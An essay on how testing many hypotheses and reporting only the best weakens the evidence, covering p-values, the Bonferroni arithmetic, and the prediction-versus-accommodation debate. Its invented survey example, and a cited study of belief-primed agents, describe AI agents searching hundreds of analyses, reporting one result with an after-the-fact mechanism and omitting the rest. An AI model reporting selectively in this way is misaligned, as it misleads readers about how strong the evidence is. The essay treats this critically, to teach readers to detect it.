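# How testing many hypotheses weakens the case for the one reported

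## How a search changes what a result shows

Researchers often test several hypotheses, or one hypothesis in several ways, and publish only the best result. That result can follow correctly from the data and still deserve less belief than it appears to, because a wide enough search will turn up something impressive even when there is no real effect. Statisticians discuss this problem under names such as multiple comparisons, data dredging and p-hacking. Philosophers of science have an older debate about whether the way someone arrived at a hypothesis affects how well the evidence supports it. AI agents (here, programs built on language models that write and run their own analysis code) have made the problem more pressing, because one agent can run hundreds of analyses in an hour and report only one.

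The *search history* of a conclusion is everything the searcher tried before choosing what to report, plus everything they would have tried had the data looked different. Readers rarely see it. How much this matters depends on how the conclusion is justified. In empirical research, the justification is usually a p-value.

### What a p-value takes for granted

A significance test starts from a null hypothesis, typically that there is no effect, for example that a drug does nothing or that a habit is unconnected to an illness. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true, provided that the researcher fixed the analysis beforehand. A small p-value means that the data fit the null hypothesis poorly. Researchers in many fields call a result "statistically significant" when p is 0.05 or less.

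People misread p-values so often that the American Statistical Association issued a statement about them, the first time it had taken a position on a specific matter of statistical practice. *The ASA Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016) explains that a p-value is neither the probability that the hypothesis under study is true nor the probability that chance alone produced the data. For example, if none of the variables in a survey are related, running enough tests will still produce some results with p = 0.001, and all of those findings will be false.

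A p-value is calculated as if the analysis had been fixed beforehand. It is how often a result at least as extreme as the real one would occur if the study were repeated many times in a world without the effect, using the same analysis each time. If the researcher would have switched to another outcome or dropped some participants whenever the first analysis disappointed, the calculation leaves out those extra chances to get an extreme result, so the p-value is too low.

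This is why the ASA statement warns that if researchers run many analyses and report only the ones that pass a threshold (a practice called *p-hacking*), the reported p-values become "essentially uninterpretable". According to the statement, the problem can arise even without a long series of formal tests, whenever a researcher chooses what to present based on the results and does not tell the reader about the choice.

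### The arithmetic of luck

The simplest case needs only multiplication. When a null hypothesis is true, a test at the 0.05 level has a 0.95 probability of correctly finding nothing. With two independent true null hypotheses, the probability that both tests find nothing is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90. Bland's *Multiple significance tests and the Bonferroni correction*, a section of his medical statistics textbook, carries this on to twenty:

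0.95^20 = 0.36, and 1 − 0.36 = 0.64.

A researcher who runs independent tests of twenty false hypotheses at the 0.05 significance level has a 64% chance of at least one false positive. The chance passes 50% at the fourteenth test and is above 99% at a hundred tests. On average, twenty such tests produce one false positive (20 × 0.05 = 1).

The 64% depends on the tests being independent. If they overlap heavily, as twenty slightly different measures of the same thing would, the expected number of false positives stays at one, but they tend to occur together, so the chance of at least one falls towards 5%. Nobody disputes the calculation otherwise. Perneger (1998), in *What's wrong with Bonferroni adjustments*, gives the same 0.64 while criticising the standard remedy. The disagreement is over what to do about it, which the section on corrections covers. Bland and Altman (1995), in *Multiple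 significance tests*, gave clinicians the rule of thumb that they should beware of a lone significant result among many non-significant ones, since it may be the one in twenty expected by chance alone. Readers can apply this rule only if they can see the non-significant results too.

### An invented survey

Here is an invented example that later sections also use. A health service gives an AI agent a large survey and asks it to look for anything of interest. The agent reports one finding, that respondents who skip breakfast report more migraines (p = 0.001). It suggests as a mechanism that blood sugar falls during a long overnight fast and low blood sugar can set off a headache. The code runs, the calculation is correct and the mechanism is plausible. But the reader does not know that the agent examined all 200 associations between twenty habits and ten complaints and picked this one because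 its p-value was the smallest.

If none of the 200 associations were real, about ten would still have p-values below 0.05, and the smallest would average about 0.005. (When the null hypothesis is true, a p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the lowest of 200 independent p-values averages 1/201.) The agent's 0.001 is lower than that, so the finding is still some evidence, but it should be compared with the smallest p-value expected from 200 tests. Although the report contains no false statements, its readers are likely to judge the 0.001 as if it came from a single test.

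How much the 200 tests matter depends on the reader. A neurologist who had suspected breakfast for years, and who opens the agent's full table only to read that row, can take the p-value of 0.001 more or less at face value, because the other 199 rows are about questions she did not ask. Rubin (2026), in *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach*, argues that p-hacking raises the rate of Type I errors (declaring an effect where there is none) on one philosophy of significance testing but not on another, which he calls the formal inference approach. Roughly, the two differ on whether an error rate belongs to the whole procedure, including unreported tests, or to the one inference that the researcher formally states. Even if Rubin is right, the reader of the agent's report is not in the neurologist's position, since that reader noticed breakfast and migraine only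 because they had the lowest p-value in the table.

### Hypotheses, analyses, arguments

The agent in the example tested 200 hypotheses on the data and reported one. Hitzig and Stegenga (2020), in *The Problem of New Evidence*, describe a smaller and more familiar case. A scientist runs a well-designed trial of a drug against heart attacks and finds no difference between the drug and placebo groups. She splits the patients by sex, then by age, and still finds nothing. When she splits them by both at once, she finds that young men on the drug had fewer heart attacks. She has now made nine comparisons (one overall, two by sex, two by age, four combined). Hitzig and Stegenga compare this with a second trial, in which the scientist decides in advance to study only young men and gets exactly the same numbers for them. Many people feel that the second trial nonetheless supports the drug better.

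Searching of this sort is ordinary work, and Hitzig and Stegenga point out that fields such as astronomy and genetics could not do without it. They think it is sometimes harmful and sometimes not. The Dutch psychologist De Groot (1956) distinguished research that explores data from research that tests a hypothesis, and held that statistical inference makes sense only for testing. On his view, the agent's association is worth finding, but it should not be given a p-value.

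A researcher with only one hypothesis can still select among analyses. In a study of skipping breakfast and migraine, for example, the researcher has to decide who counts as skipping breakfast, whether to leave out people on migraine medication, whether to adjust for sleep and income, and which statistical model to fit. One complete set of choices is a *specification*, and five yes-or-no choices produce 32 specifications. Many will be defensible, but they can give different results.

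Such a search is no longer laborious. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave AI agents four contested questions, each with a real dataset. One was whether coffee affects health, with data from a large US health survey. Each agent fitted ten specifications in each of ten rounds, reviewing its earlier results between rounds, and then chose one of the hundred as its final report. A run took about fifteen minutes and cost about $1.68. At that price, fitting a hundred specifications for each of the 200 associations in the invented survey would cost about $340.

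Before starting, each agent had received a short statement of belief about its question, and agents with opposing beliefs reached opposing conclusions from the same data. They did so even after the experimenters shuffled one dataset to remove any connection between the two quantities under study, although the gap was then smaller. Reviewers read summaries of the final reports that were about as detailed as a journal article. An AI reviewer found no major methodological error in 137 of the 160 reports, and a majority of three human reviewers with doctoral-level training cleared 31 of the 40 that they read. The human reviewers agreed with one another only weakly, so the exact pass rates are somewhat uncertain. The stated beliefs also pushed the agents toward particular conclusions, and agents without them might be less biased. Even so, most reports passed review, and reading one carefully would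 not have revealed the other ninety-nine.

Selection can also happen among arguments for a single claim, without any data or p-values. For example, a system asked to defend a position might draft fifty arguments and show the reader only the one that a scoring model rates most convincing. This is called *best-of-N selection*, where N is the number of candidates. It isn't multiple testing in the usual sense, because the claim was fixed from the start. But scores are imperfect, and the top scorer among fifty is likely to rank first partly because of a scoring error, such as a gap in its reasoning that didn't lower its score. The more candidates there are, the more chances there are for an error of this kind.

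The agent in the invented report also selected its mechanism this way. If late dinners and back pain had given the lowest p-value, the agent would have looked for a reason why late dinners cause back pain, and it would very likely have found one. Elster (2010), in *Explaining Social Behavior*, describes human scholars who find a set of variables that fits, look for a causal story to go with it, and then write the paper as if the story had come first. He calls this "bogus science".

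### Discovery and justification

The view that an idea's merit does not depend on how anyone reached it became widely accepted in the philosophy of science, and it seems to count against the worry that searching through many hypotheses weakens the case for the one reported. Reichenbach (1938), in *Experience and Prediction*, distinguished how a mathematician finds a theorem from how he presents it to the public, and called the two the context of discovery and the context of justification. He wrote that real thinking is vague, fluctuating and full of skipped steps, and that describing it is a job for psychology, while the theory of knowledge deals with a tidy logical substitute, a "rational reconstruction". Karl Popper similarly held, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery*, that how a new idea occurs to someone may interest psychologists but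 is irrelevant to the logical analysis of knowledge. Reichenbach is often read as holding the same view, but his own purpose was more complicated. Richardson (2006), in *Freedom in a Scientific Society*, shows that he thought a community has to construct justification by agreeing on a shared language in which its members can check one another's claims.

The principle that a search doesn't change what a result shows seems right because it holds in many cases. A proof found on the two-hundredth attempt is as valid as one found on the first, because checking a proof means going through its steps, and the failed attempts are not among them. Similarly, a chemist's hypothesis is no worse for having come from a dream or from envy of a colleague.

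A p-value describes how often a procedure would produce such a result, and the failed tests are part of that procedure. If the procedure was to run 200 tests and keep the best, a reconstruction that mentions one test describes a different procedure. Hitzig and Stegenga make the same point about their two trials. The data match, but a full description of the evidence includes how the scientist obtained it, which differs between the trials. Reichenbach himself did not think that a reconstruction could be arbitrary, and he tied it to actual thinking by what he called a postulate of correspondence. The agent's tidy report arguably fails even by his standard, though he was writing about trains of thought, and we can only guess what he would have said about unreported tests.

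Despite his scorn, Elster accepts the principle for the natural sciences, where a hypothesis's origins do not matter because scientists can test it on an indefinite number of new observations. In the social sciences and the humanities, the data are often finite, and the observations that suggested a hypothesis may be the only ones available to support it. If the health service can afford a second survey, it can test breakfast and migraine there, and how the agent came by the idea no longer matters. If the first survey is all there is, the 200 tests must be considered when judging its evidence.

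Some philosophers would resist letting the history of a search affect how we judge its result. Leplin, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) quotes as typical of many, objects that a theorist's hopes, knowledge and intentions do not seem to bear on the standing of the theory. He is comparing theories built to fit known facts with theories that predicted them. That comparison need not involve any count of tests, and whether the order of events should matter there is a fair question.

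## Deciding whether the order of hypothesis and evidence matters

Leplin's objection concerns whether a hypothesis was built to fit its evidence. A hypothesis *predicts* a piece of evidence if it fits the evidence but nobody used that evidence to build it. It *accommodates* the evidence if someone built it to fit. A hypothesis can therefore predict evidence that was already known. Dellsén (2025) notes in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction* that philosophers often credit Einstein's general relativity with predicting a peculiarity of Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about well before, because the peculiarity seemingly wasn't used to construct the theory. *Predictivism* is the view that evidence supports a hypothesis more strongly when the hypothesis predicted it than when the hypothesis accommodated it.

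The agent in the invented survey saw that people who skip breakfast report more migraines and only then offered a hypothesis about why, which is accommodation. If predictivism is true, that is a reason to trust the finding less, even before considering the other 199 associations. Otherwise, a sceptical reader needs another reason for doubt.

### Five ages at death

In *A Theory of Probable Inference*, the American logician Charles Sanders Peirce (1883) set out the rule that anyone generalising from a sample must name the property they will look for before examining the sample. This is called *predesignation*. To show what goes wrong without it, Peirce took the first five poets in a biographical dictionary, whose ages at death were 48, 76, 84, 48 and 45. He then listed some properties that all five numbers share, though nobody would expect the sixth poet's age to share them. The difference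 between the two digits, divided by three, always leaves a remainder of one. So does the first digit raised to the power of the second. The sum of the prime factors, counting one as a prime, is always divisible by three. (For 48 the factors are 1, 2, 2, 2, 2 and 3, which add up to 12.)

The first of these properties would pass a significance test. It holds for 33 of the 90 two-digit numbers, so if all of them were equally likely ages at death, the chance of five in a row having it would be (33/90)^5, or about 0.007. That figure applies only if the property was chosen before looking at the ages. Peirce could keep inventing properties, and among a few hundred that each hold for about a third of the numbers, one or two should hold for all five ages by luck.

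The example is persuasive partly because the properties are absurd. Even if Peirce had named the digit property in advance, for no reason, and the five ages had fit it, few people would bet that the sixth poet's age would fit too. The inference therefore has two faults: there was no reason to expect such a pattern, and the search was wide. The survey has only the second fault, because a link between skipping breakfast and migraine is not absurd. A reader who relies on common sense to reject bad patterns will therefore not reject this one.

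### Whewell, Mill and Keynes

The dispute began before Peirce wrote. Scientists of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries often explained what they saw by postulating things nobody could see, and critics complained that anyone can adjust such a hypothesis until it fits. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the English historian and philosopher of science William Whewell answered that a theory that correctly predicts a surprising result cannot have done so by chance, and so must be true. John Stuart Mill disagreed, writing that successful predictions are well suited to impress "the ignorant vulgar" and that it was strange for scientific thinkers to put much weight on them. Maher (1988), in *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*, lists Leibniz, Huygens, Peirce, Popper and Kuhn on Whewell's side, and Keynes among those on Mill's.

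Whewell's "must be true" goes too far, since false theories have made surprising predictions that came out right. Syrjänen (2022), in the doctoral dissertation *The Epistemic Role of Prediction in Science*, describes a case that Tulodziecki documented in 2017. A nineteenth-century theory held that decaying matter gives off something that travels through the air and causes disease. Researchers used the theory to derive a law connecting deaths from cholera with the elevation of the soil. They tested the law in small districts of London and in other cities, with data that had not been used to build it, and it held every time. None of the theory's central claims survives in the modern germ theory.

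John Maynard Keynes (1921), in *A Treatise on Probability*, called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary" and explained why people believe in it. Someone who proposes a hypothesis before seeing the data usually has some reason for it in what they already know, and the data then add to that support. Someone who draws a hypothesis from the data may have no other support for it. The earlier hypothesis is then better supported because of the prior knowledge behind it, so if it was only a guess, proposing it first adds nothing to its value.

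Suppose that, given what was known before the survey, the link between breakfast and migraine had a one in five chance of being real, and a link between late dinners and back pain had a one in a hundred chance. Suppose also that the survey's result for each link is fifty times more probable if the link is real than if it is not. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of the breakfast link rises to about 93% and that of the dinner link to about 34%. The difference comes entirely from what was known beforehand, so it would be the same if the researcher had thought of both links only after seeing the data.

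The philosopher Colin Howson extended this to theories with adjustable parts. Suppose two rival theories each have a prior probability of 0.3. One entails the evidence without adjustment. The other leaves a number open and entails the evidence only if that number has one particular value out of ten equally likely ones. A researcher looks at the evidence and fills in that value. The completed theory fits as well as its rival, but its prior probability was only 0.03 because it makes a more specific claim, so it remains one-tenth as probable. Again, the calculation does not depend on whether the researcher chose the value before or after seeing the evidence.

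Keynes compares one hypothesis proposed before the evidence with one proposed after it, but he does not discuss testing two hundred. Someone who agrees with him could say that the low prior probability of an arbitrary association already accounts for the number of hypotheses tested. Whether that is enough depends on whether one accepts the likelihood principle (roughly, that data bear on a hypothesis only through how probable the hypothesis makes them), which the section on corrections covers.

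### Hypotheses read off the data

Some predictivists have held that evidence gives no support to a hypothesis built to fit it. Ronald Giere (1984) argued that when a scientist uses known facts to build a model, those facts "had no chance of refuting the hypothesis", so the model's fit with them does not support it. Giere's description applies fairly well to Peirce's exercise.

Howson thought that the argument confuses the hypothesis with the experiment. A given fact either contradicts a stated hypothesis or does not. The element of chance lies in the experiment, which could have come out differently. He also offered a counterexample in which tickets are drawn from an urn containing black and white tickets in an unknown proportion, and each ticket is put back after its colour is noted. If 620 of 1,000 draws are black, the natural hypothesis is that the proportion of black tickets lies within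 about 0.03 of 0.62. That hypothesis comes straight from the data, and by the ordinary standards of statistics the data support it very well. Douglas and Magnus (2013), in their literature survey *State of the field*, repeat a more everyday example. A woman measures her desk with a tape measure, reads off 150 centimetres, and concludes that the desk is between 149 and 151 centimetres wide, without needing to guess the width first.

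Dellsén adds that Giere's view has an absurd consequence. Suppose a hypothesis has successfully predicted a long series of results, and a scientist then changes it slightly to cover one new result as well. On Giere's view, the new version has no support at all, because it was designed to fit every result, old and new, while the original keeps all its support even though it fails to cover the new result.

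The urn differs from the five poets in how the same procedure would have performed on other data. If 300 of the draws had been black, the procedure would have led to a hypothesis near 0.30, which would also have been close to the truth. In the long run, intervals of that width contain the true proportion about 95% of the time. If the poets had died at other ages, Peirce would have found other shared properties, and those would have failed for the next poet too. The philosopher Deborah Mayo describes this difference in terms of severe tests, which the section on corrections explains. The urn's background theory (tickets of two colours, drawn at random) is also not in question, so only one number is left open, whereas Peirce could try any operation on the two digits of a poet's age.

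Few philosophers now defend Giere's position. Philosophers usually distinguish *strong* predictivism, which holds that prediction is better in itself, from *weak* predictivism, which holds that prediction is a sign of something else that is good. Most later accounts are versions of weak predictivism, and they differ over what prediction is a sign of.

### Ninety-nine coin tosses

The best-known argument that the order matters comes from Maher. One subject watches someone toss an apparently normal coin 99 times, then states those results and guesses that the 100th toss will be heads. Another subject states all 100 results before the first toss, also ending with heads, and the first 99 tosses come out exactly as stated. Both subjects have made the same claim about the 100 tosses, and the same 99 results support it. Yet the people Maher asked put the probability of heads on the last toss at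 about one half in the first case and close to one in the second.

The calculation supports them. Let *m* be the probability, before any tosses, that the subject has a reliable method of forecasting this coin. For the subject who only repeats what he saw, the 99 results are no evidence about whether he has such a method. The probability of heads on the hundredth toss is then *m* + ½(1 − *m*), a formula that Hudson derives, following Howson and Franklin. If *m* is one in a million, this is barely above one half. For the forecaster, the 99 results test the method. A guesser would get them all right with a probability of (½)^99, which is less than one in 10^29. So even if *m* is one in a million, her success makes it practically certain that she has a method and that the hundredth toss will land heads.

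Maher's forecaster persuades us because we do not know whether her method is reliable. His proof requires that the probability of a reliable method be neither 0 nor 1. If we knew that she was guessing, we would attribute her 99 successes to luck and still give the next toss even odds. If we knew that both subjects had a perfect method, we would believe both. He also needs to rule out some odd arrangements. For instance, an experimenter might toss the coin in advance and stage the version with the watching subject only if the hundredth toss had come up heads. Learning that a subject had only watched would then itself be evidence for heads.

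The argument also assumes that nobody selected the forecaster for her record. With ten tosses instead of 99, a guesser has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting them all right. If 1,024 people guess, at least one of them will probably have a perfect record (the chance is about 63%). Someone who meets only that person will be as impressed as Maher's respondents were, and will trust her too much even though she made her predictions in advance. With 99 tosses, a perfect record would be extremely unlikely even if everyone on earth guessed, which is partly why Maher's example seems so decisive.

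Marc Lange (2001) changed the example so that the 99 tosses alternate strictly between tails and heads, and both subjects say that the hundredth will continue the pattern. Most people then trust the two subjects about equally. According to Lange, we suspect in Maher's version that the list of results is an arbitrary conjunction, a string of claims so unconnected that confirming some of them gives no reason to believe the rest. The forecaster's success is evidence that something connects the results on her list, even if we can't see what. When the tosses alternate, we can already see the pattern, so we learn nothing more from hearing that someone forecast it. John Worrall rejects both readings in *Prediction and accommodation revisited* (2013). He argues that Maher has found no scientifically significant way in which the order in time matters, and that Lange's arbitrary conjunctions do not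 explain the examples either.

Maher cites Mendeleev's periodic table as a real case in which the order mattered. In 1871 Mendeleev, whose table arranged the 62 known elements by atomic weight, filled its gaps with detailed descriptions of undiscovered elements. Chemists were sceptical. Others had already looked for patterns among the elements, and when Newlands presented one to the Chemical Society in 1866, someone asked whether he had tried alphabetical order. Gallium was discovered in 1875 and scandium in 1879, and both matched Mendeleev's descriptions. Confidence in his remaining predictions rose sharply. Maher argues that adding two elements to 62 cannot explain this rise, and that chemists had instead become more confident in Mendeleev's method. Douglas and Magnus, however, find the historical record unclear on how far the predictions persuaded chemists and how far the table's neat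 arrangement of known facts did.

### What the order can be a sign of

When chemists found that some substances gain weight as they burn, defenders of phlogiston, a substance that burning supposedly releases, proposed that phlogiston has negative weight. This fitted the facts but clashed with almost everything else people believed about weight. Peter Lipton called this fudging. Scientists who already know a fact may distort a theory to fit it, which they cannot do if they don't yet know the fact. A critic can reply that readers can examine the theory and see the distortion for themselves. Lipton answered that scientists are poor judges of their own repairs and may sincerely think a patched theory coherent, so it is useful for others to know that the theory was built to fit facts its makers already knew.

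Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober (2004) point to *overfitting*, in which a model follows the accidents of one dataset so closely that it does badly on the next. Adding adjustable parameters always lets a model fit the data at least as well, so good fit alone is a poor guide to how well it will predict. They use a formula by Akaike that estimates predictive accuracy by taking the logarithm of the probability that the model's best-fitting version gives to the data and subtracting the number of adjustable parameters. An extra parameter improves the score only if it raises that logarithm by more than one. Hitchcock and Sober imagine two scientists with the same data. Penny Predictor proposed her theory after seeing some of the data and predicted the rest, while Annie Accommodator saw all of it before proposing hers. Who predicted what makes no difference if we can read both theories and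 compute both scores, but otherwise Penny's success is evidence that she did not overfit. Hitchcock and Sober decline to say how often real science resembles either situation.

Worrall's account concerns theories with details that must be filled in from data. The wave theory of light, for example, does not specify the wavelength of sodium light. A physicist can shine sodium light through two slits, measure the bright and dark bands, and calculate the wavelength from them. The wave theory with this wavelength added fits the bands perfectly, but it would be strange to offer that fit as evidence that light is a wave, since the calculation assumed it. Worrall says that the bands support the more specific theory only if there is independent support for the wave theory. If the specific theory then correctly predicts the result of a different experiment without further adjustment, that success also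 supports the wave theory.

*Novelty, coherence, and Mendeleev's periodic table* explains that Worrall's writings contain two versions of this view. In the first, evidence counts fully if the theorist did not *use* it. In the second, it counts fully if the theorist did not *need* it, because the theory has no open parameter for the evidence to fill. To apply the first version, a reader has to know what was in the theorist's mind, which historians with access to letters and drafts have had trouble establishing. The second requires knowing only the theory, but it has its own problems. The standard model of particle physics has more than twenty parameters that physicists fix by experiment, and it seems odd that none of those measurements should count in its favour.

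Roger White (2003) and Eric Barnes are closer to Maher, because they look at the person who puts the theory forward. White compares a theorist to an archer. If she designed her theory to entail the result, we learn nothing about her aim from the fact that it does. If she didn't, we have some evidence that whatever led her to the theory tends to lead to true ones. Barnes asks why someone endorsed a theory rather than how they built it. When a reputable scientist publicly commits to a theory before having observations of one of its consequences, other people can infer that she has reasons, even if she has not spelled them out. If the consequence turns out to be true, those reasons become more credible too.

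White claims that some advantage would remain even for an observer with all the relevant evidence and background knowledge, because no one can fully know how reliable our methods of weighing evidence are. On the other accounts, the advantage shrinks as the reader learns more.

### With everything on the table

Syrjänen builds his case against predictivism on that concession. He says that in the coin tosses and similar examples, the person judging can't see the theory or the evidence, whereas in science people can normally see both. He imagines two theorists who study earthquakes. One reads well-established geology, concludes that a certain geological event makes an earthquake more likely, and then finds that long-term records from around the world agree. The other notices the correlation in the same records and then finds that the same geology explains it. Both end up with the same theory,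 records and geology, so Syrjänen sees no reason to trust one more than the other. This seems right, provided that only one correlation was examined.

He deals with overfitting in a similar way. Suppose one researcher fits a model to 200 observations and successfully predicts another 200, while a second fits a model to all 400. If the models are about equally simple and both researchers took the usual precautions, he finds no compelling reason to prefer the first model. On fudging, he quotes editors in management research who say that patched-up theories can be recognized by their tortured introductions and by measures that do not match the concepts.

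Mayo had argued that researchers who search a dataset for significant results and only then state their hypotheses are likely to report chance findings, so hypotheses stated in advance deserve more trust. Syrjänen replies that hypotheses stated in advance have a matching weakness, since a researcher committed to one can p-hack until the data seem to support it. To compare the two biases, he cites a simulation by Murphy and Aguinis (2019) in which the true effect was 0.20. One of the less favourable settings had 40% of researchers misbehaving, samples of 100, and ten results to choose from. In that setting, picking the best support for a hypothesis stated in advance inflated the average reported effect to 0.258, and searching the results for a hypothesis inflated it almost equally, to 0.264. When 80% of researchers misbehaved and those searching for a hypothesis could use results from the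 whole field, the figures were 0.316 and 0.417 respectively.

These numbers are for human researchers choosing among at most ten results, except for the hunters who could draw on a whole field. The agent in the invented survey had 200 and could search them without concealment or guilt, so the near-tie that Syrjänen relies on is little evidence about such a case. But his broader point still holds, because a prediction made in advance can also come out of a search. If hundreds of laboratories each test a bold hypothesis and journals publish mainly the successes, the laboratories are in the position of the 1,024 people guessing coins, and many of the published successes will be luck even if every laboratory named its hypothesis first. He cites the Open Science Collaboration's 2015 attempt to repeat a hundred psychology studies, in which surprising original results were among the least likely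 to hold up.

According to Dellsén, accommodation has an advantage of its own. A scientist who has publicly committed to a hypothesis has a motive to make the data agree with it. If the data existed before the hypothesis, nobody can have faked them to fit it, so learning that a scientist accommodated the data gives us some reason to think them accurate. He considers this compatible with weak predictivism, because the order can be a sign of several things at once, some of which may favor prediction and others accommodation. In the invented survey, the health service collected the answers long before the agent had any hypothesis, so we needn't worry that someone faked them to support the claim about breakfast. Syrjänen thinks outright fraud is too rare to matter much. For this survey, the agent's freedom to choose among results is a far larger concern.

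Douglas and Magnus accept that prediction would be less valuable if scientists had complete knowledge of the evidence and the theories, but they answer that scientists never do. They think a successful prediction gives assurance about different things in different settings, such as the absence of overfitting in one and a sound theory in another, and that looking for a single virtue behind them all would be a mistake. Syrjänen himself sets apart one kind of case in which inspection is impossible. Climate models contain so many interacting processes and tuned parameters that it may be unclear why a model matches past records, so climate scientists prefer to judge models on data they didn't use for tuning.

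### When the order tells a judge something

These accounts disagree more about what to call the debate than about what a reader should do. Apart from White's residual advantage, they support the working rule that the order of hypothesis and evidence matters when it gives the reader information about something they cannot inspect directly. If they can inspect it, what they find settles the matter and the order adds nothing.

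The order of hypothesis and evidence can indicate how plausible the hypothesis was beforehand. An expert who proposed a hypothesis before seeing the data probably had reasons for it, and a reader who doesn't know those reasons can still infer that they exist. A reader who knows the reasons should weigh them directly, as Keynes would have said.

Whether the order matters can depend on how easily a reader can see the author's freedom to fit the data. Anyone can count the parameters in a simple formula and see what the data had to fill in. With a large statistical model, or an analysis whose specification the author chose from dozens, the reader may not be able to tell how much room there was for adjustment. In that case, success on data the author had not seen is informative, but a good fit to the data that shaped the model is not.

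Selective reporting is harder to inspect because the report omits what the reader needs. Syrjänen's two theorists are equally credible only if "everything on the table" includes the correlations that they looked at and dropped. A reader could study all of the data, the code and the hypothesis about breakfast without learning about the other 199 associations. With the full table of 200, the reader could judge how much evidence the best of 200 provides without asking whether the hypothesis or the evidence came first. Peter Achinstein took a similar view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Prediction versus Accommodation*, he argued that predictivism seems plausible only because of other factors, such as the procedure that selected the evidence.

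Because the order is useful information, reports of it need to be trustworthy. Douglas and Magnus describe a scientist who secretly gathers evidence, fits her theory to it, publicly predicts that the evidence will turn up, and then repeats the experiment. An AI agent could create the same false impression without intending to deceive, by writing up its final hypothesis as if it had started with it. A claim that a hypothesis came first is about as reliable as the record supporting it, so some researchers file a dated plan before they see their data. This practice, called preregistration, has its own section below.

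### Proofs, and the ability to find them

Failed attempts do not weaken a proof (see section one), because a reader or a program can check every step. Under the working rule, the prover's record adds nothing because the judge can inspect everything the conclusion depends on. Maher's forecaster, by contrast, needed a record of success because we could not check her claim about the hundredth toss before the coin fell.

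A claim about the prover is different. Imagine an AI company that gives its system fifty unsolved problems, each with the same fixed budget, and obtains two checked proofs. It keeps going for some months, until the system has made thirty attempts at every problem, and by then it has 35. Numbers like these need no improvement in the system. If each attempt at each problem had a 4% chance of success, the first round would yield two proofs on average, and thirty rounds would solve about 71% of the problems, since 1 − 0.96^30 = 0.71. (Real problems differ in difficulty, so later rounds would usually add fewer.)

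All 35 theorems are equally well established, and mathematicians can use any of them without knowing how many attempts it took. But "our system solved 35 of 50 open problems" suggests an ability that the system has only if someone gives it thirty tries and can reliably recognise a correct one. For a mathematician who wants to know what a single run will do with her own problem, the relevant figure is two in fifty. If the company had listed only the problems it eventually solved, readers could not work out either figure, even though every proof on the list would still be valid.

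The exemption covers only what the checker verifies. If someone mistranslated the original problem into formal language, a system making thousands of attempts is quite likely to find a proof that exploits the error, because that is often the easiest proof. The proof is then valid, but it proves a different theorem from the one intended. The translation is short enough to read, so readers can again check it directly.

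### The mechanism in the survey report

The agent found the association first, then proposed that the long fast lowers blood sugar and so triggers headaches. By Giere's standard, the association cannot support this explanation, while by Keynes's, the timing is irrelevant. Under the working rule, the support depends on what the reader can check.

The fact that the agent produced an explanation is almost no evidence for the breakfast link, since it would very likely have found one for whichever hypothesis came out best. But people can study whether low blood sugar sets off headaches without using this survey. If there is good evidence for that from elsewhere, it raises the prior plausibility of the breakfast link whether the agent consulted it before or after running the tests, just as geology supported both of Syrjänen's earthquake theorists. If the explanation's only support is that it sounds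 right, the p-value is the only evidence for the link.

Worrall's question about open parameters also applies to the agent's explanation, though that explanation contains no equations. Suppose the survey had shown fewer migraines among people who skip breakfast. The agent might have written, about as plausibly, that they avoid attacks set off by coffee, cheese or some other common breakfast food. When an explanation could as easily have gone the other way, its direction comes from the data, so the direction of the association is no evidence for it.

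The mechanism has consequences beyond the finding it was written to explain. If a long fast is responsible, then among people who skip breakfast, those who eat dinner late should have fewer migraines than those who eat early, and attacks should be more common late in the morning than after lunch. If the survey asked about mealtimes and the timing of headaches, the health service could check both predictions today. The results would be strong evidence only if the agent had not looked at those columns before settling on its explanation. Its report does not mention them, but the agent may have looked and found nothing worth reporting.

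## Finding out what was tried

The agent's report on breakfast and migraine omits 199 other associations, and perhaps an analysis of mealtimes that found nothing. To judge the report's p-value, someone at the health service has to reconstruct the search. They can ask which other hypotheses the agent examined, how many specifications it fitted for each, whether anyone discarded whole runs, and what the agent would have done if the data had looked different. These questions get harder to answer in that order, since the last is about analyses that never took place. The same questions apply to human researchers.

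### Other hypotheses

The variables in a dataset give a rough idea of how large the search could have been. Anyone with the survey's questionnaire could count the 200 pairs to test. Subgroups add many more possible tests. For each yes-or-no trait, a researcher can look at the people who have it, the people who don't, or everyone, so *k* traits allow 3^*k* comparisons. Two traits give the nine comparisons that Hitzig and Stegenga's scientist made in her heart attack trial, and five would give 243.

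Sometimes the report itself describes the search. In *The era of the statisticAIn?*, the epidemiologist Kucharski gave a real behavioural dataset on 100 people to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and asked whether it contained any interesting patterns. Within minutes the agent reported that its strongest significant finding was that people with more education had fewer leisure activities a month (p = 0.019), and that it had run all the pairwise correlations and group comparisons. A reader still needs to know how many variables there were. Ten variables, for example, would make 45 pairs. If none of them were related and the 45 p-values were independent, the smallest would average 1/46, or about 0.022, so p = 0.019 would be about what luck alone produces.

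If a report doesn't describe what else was tested, a reader has to look for signs of it. The methods section may list outcomes that are missing from the results. The finding may apply only to an oddly specific group, such as young men. Or the study may have collected far more data than its stated question needed, such as survey answers on ten complaints for a report about one.

### Specifications for one hypothesis

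Researchers can also try several analyses of a single hypothesis and report only one. *False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) measured how much a few common liberties with data collection and analysis raise the rate of false positives. It simulated 15,000 experiments in which the conditions did not differ, starting with 20 observations per condition, and counted how often a researcher taking a given liberty could report p < 0.05. With a single test chosen in advance, the rate would be 5%.

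| Liberty taken | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| Measure two related outcomes and report either one, or their average | 9.5% |
| Test, and if the result is not significant, add 10 observations per condition and test again | 7.7% |
| Report the result with or without adjusting for gender, or report an interaction with gender | 11.7% |
| Run three conditions and report any two of them, or the trend across all three | 12.6% |
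| The first two together | 14.4% |
| The first three together | 30.9% |
| All four together | 60.7% |

None of these liberties looks serious alone. If each added a separate chance of error, all four together would give a rate of about 36% (1 − 0.905 × 0.923 × 0.883 × 0.874). The actual rate is much higher because the choices can be combined. The researcher can test each outcome with each way of handling gender, for each pair of conditions, at either sample size, which comes to several dozen tests.

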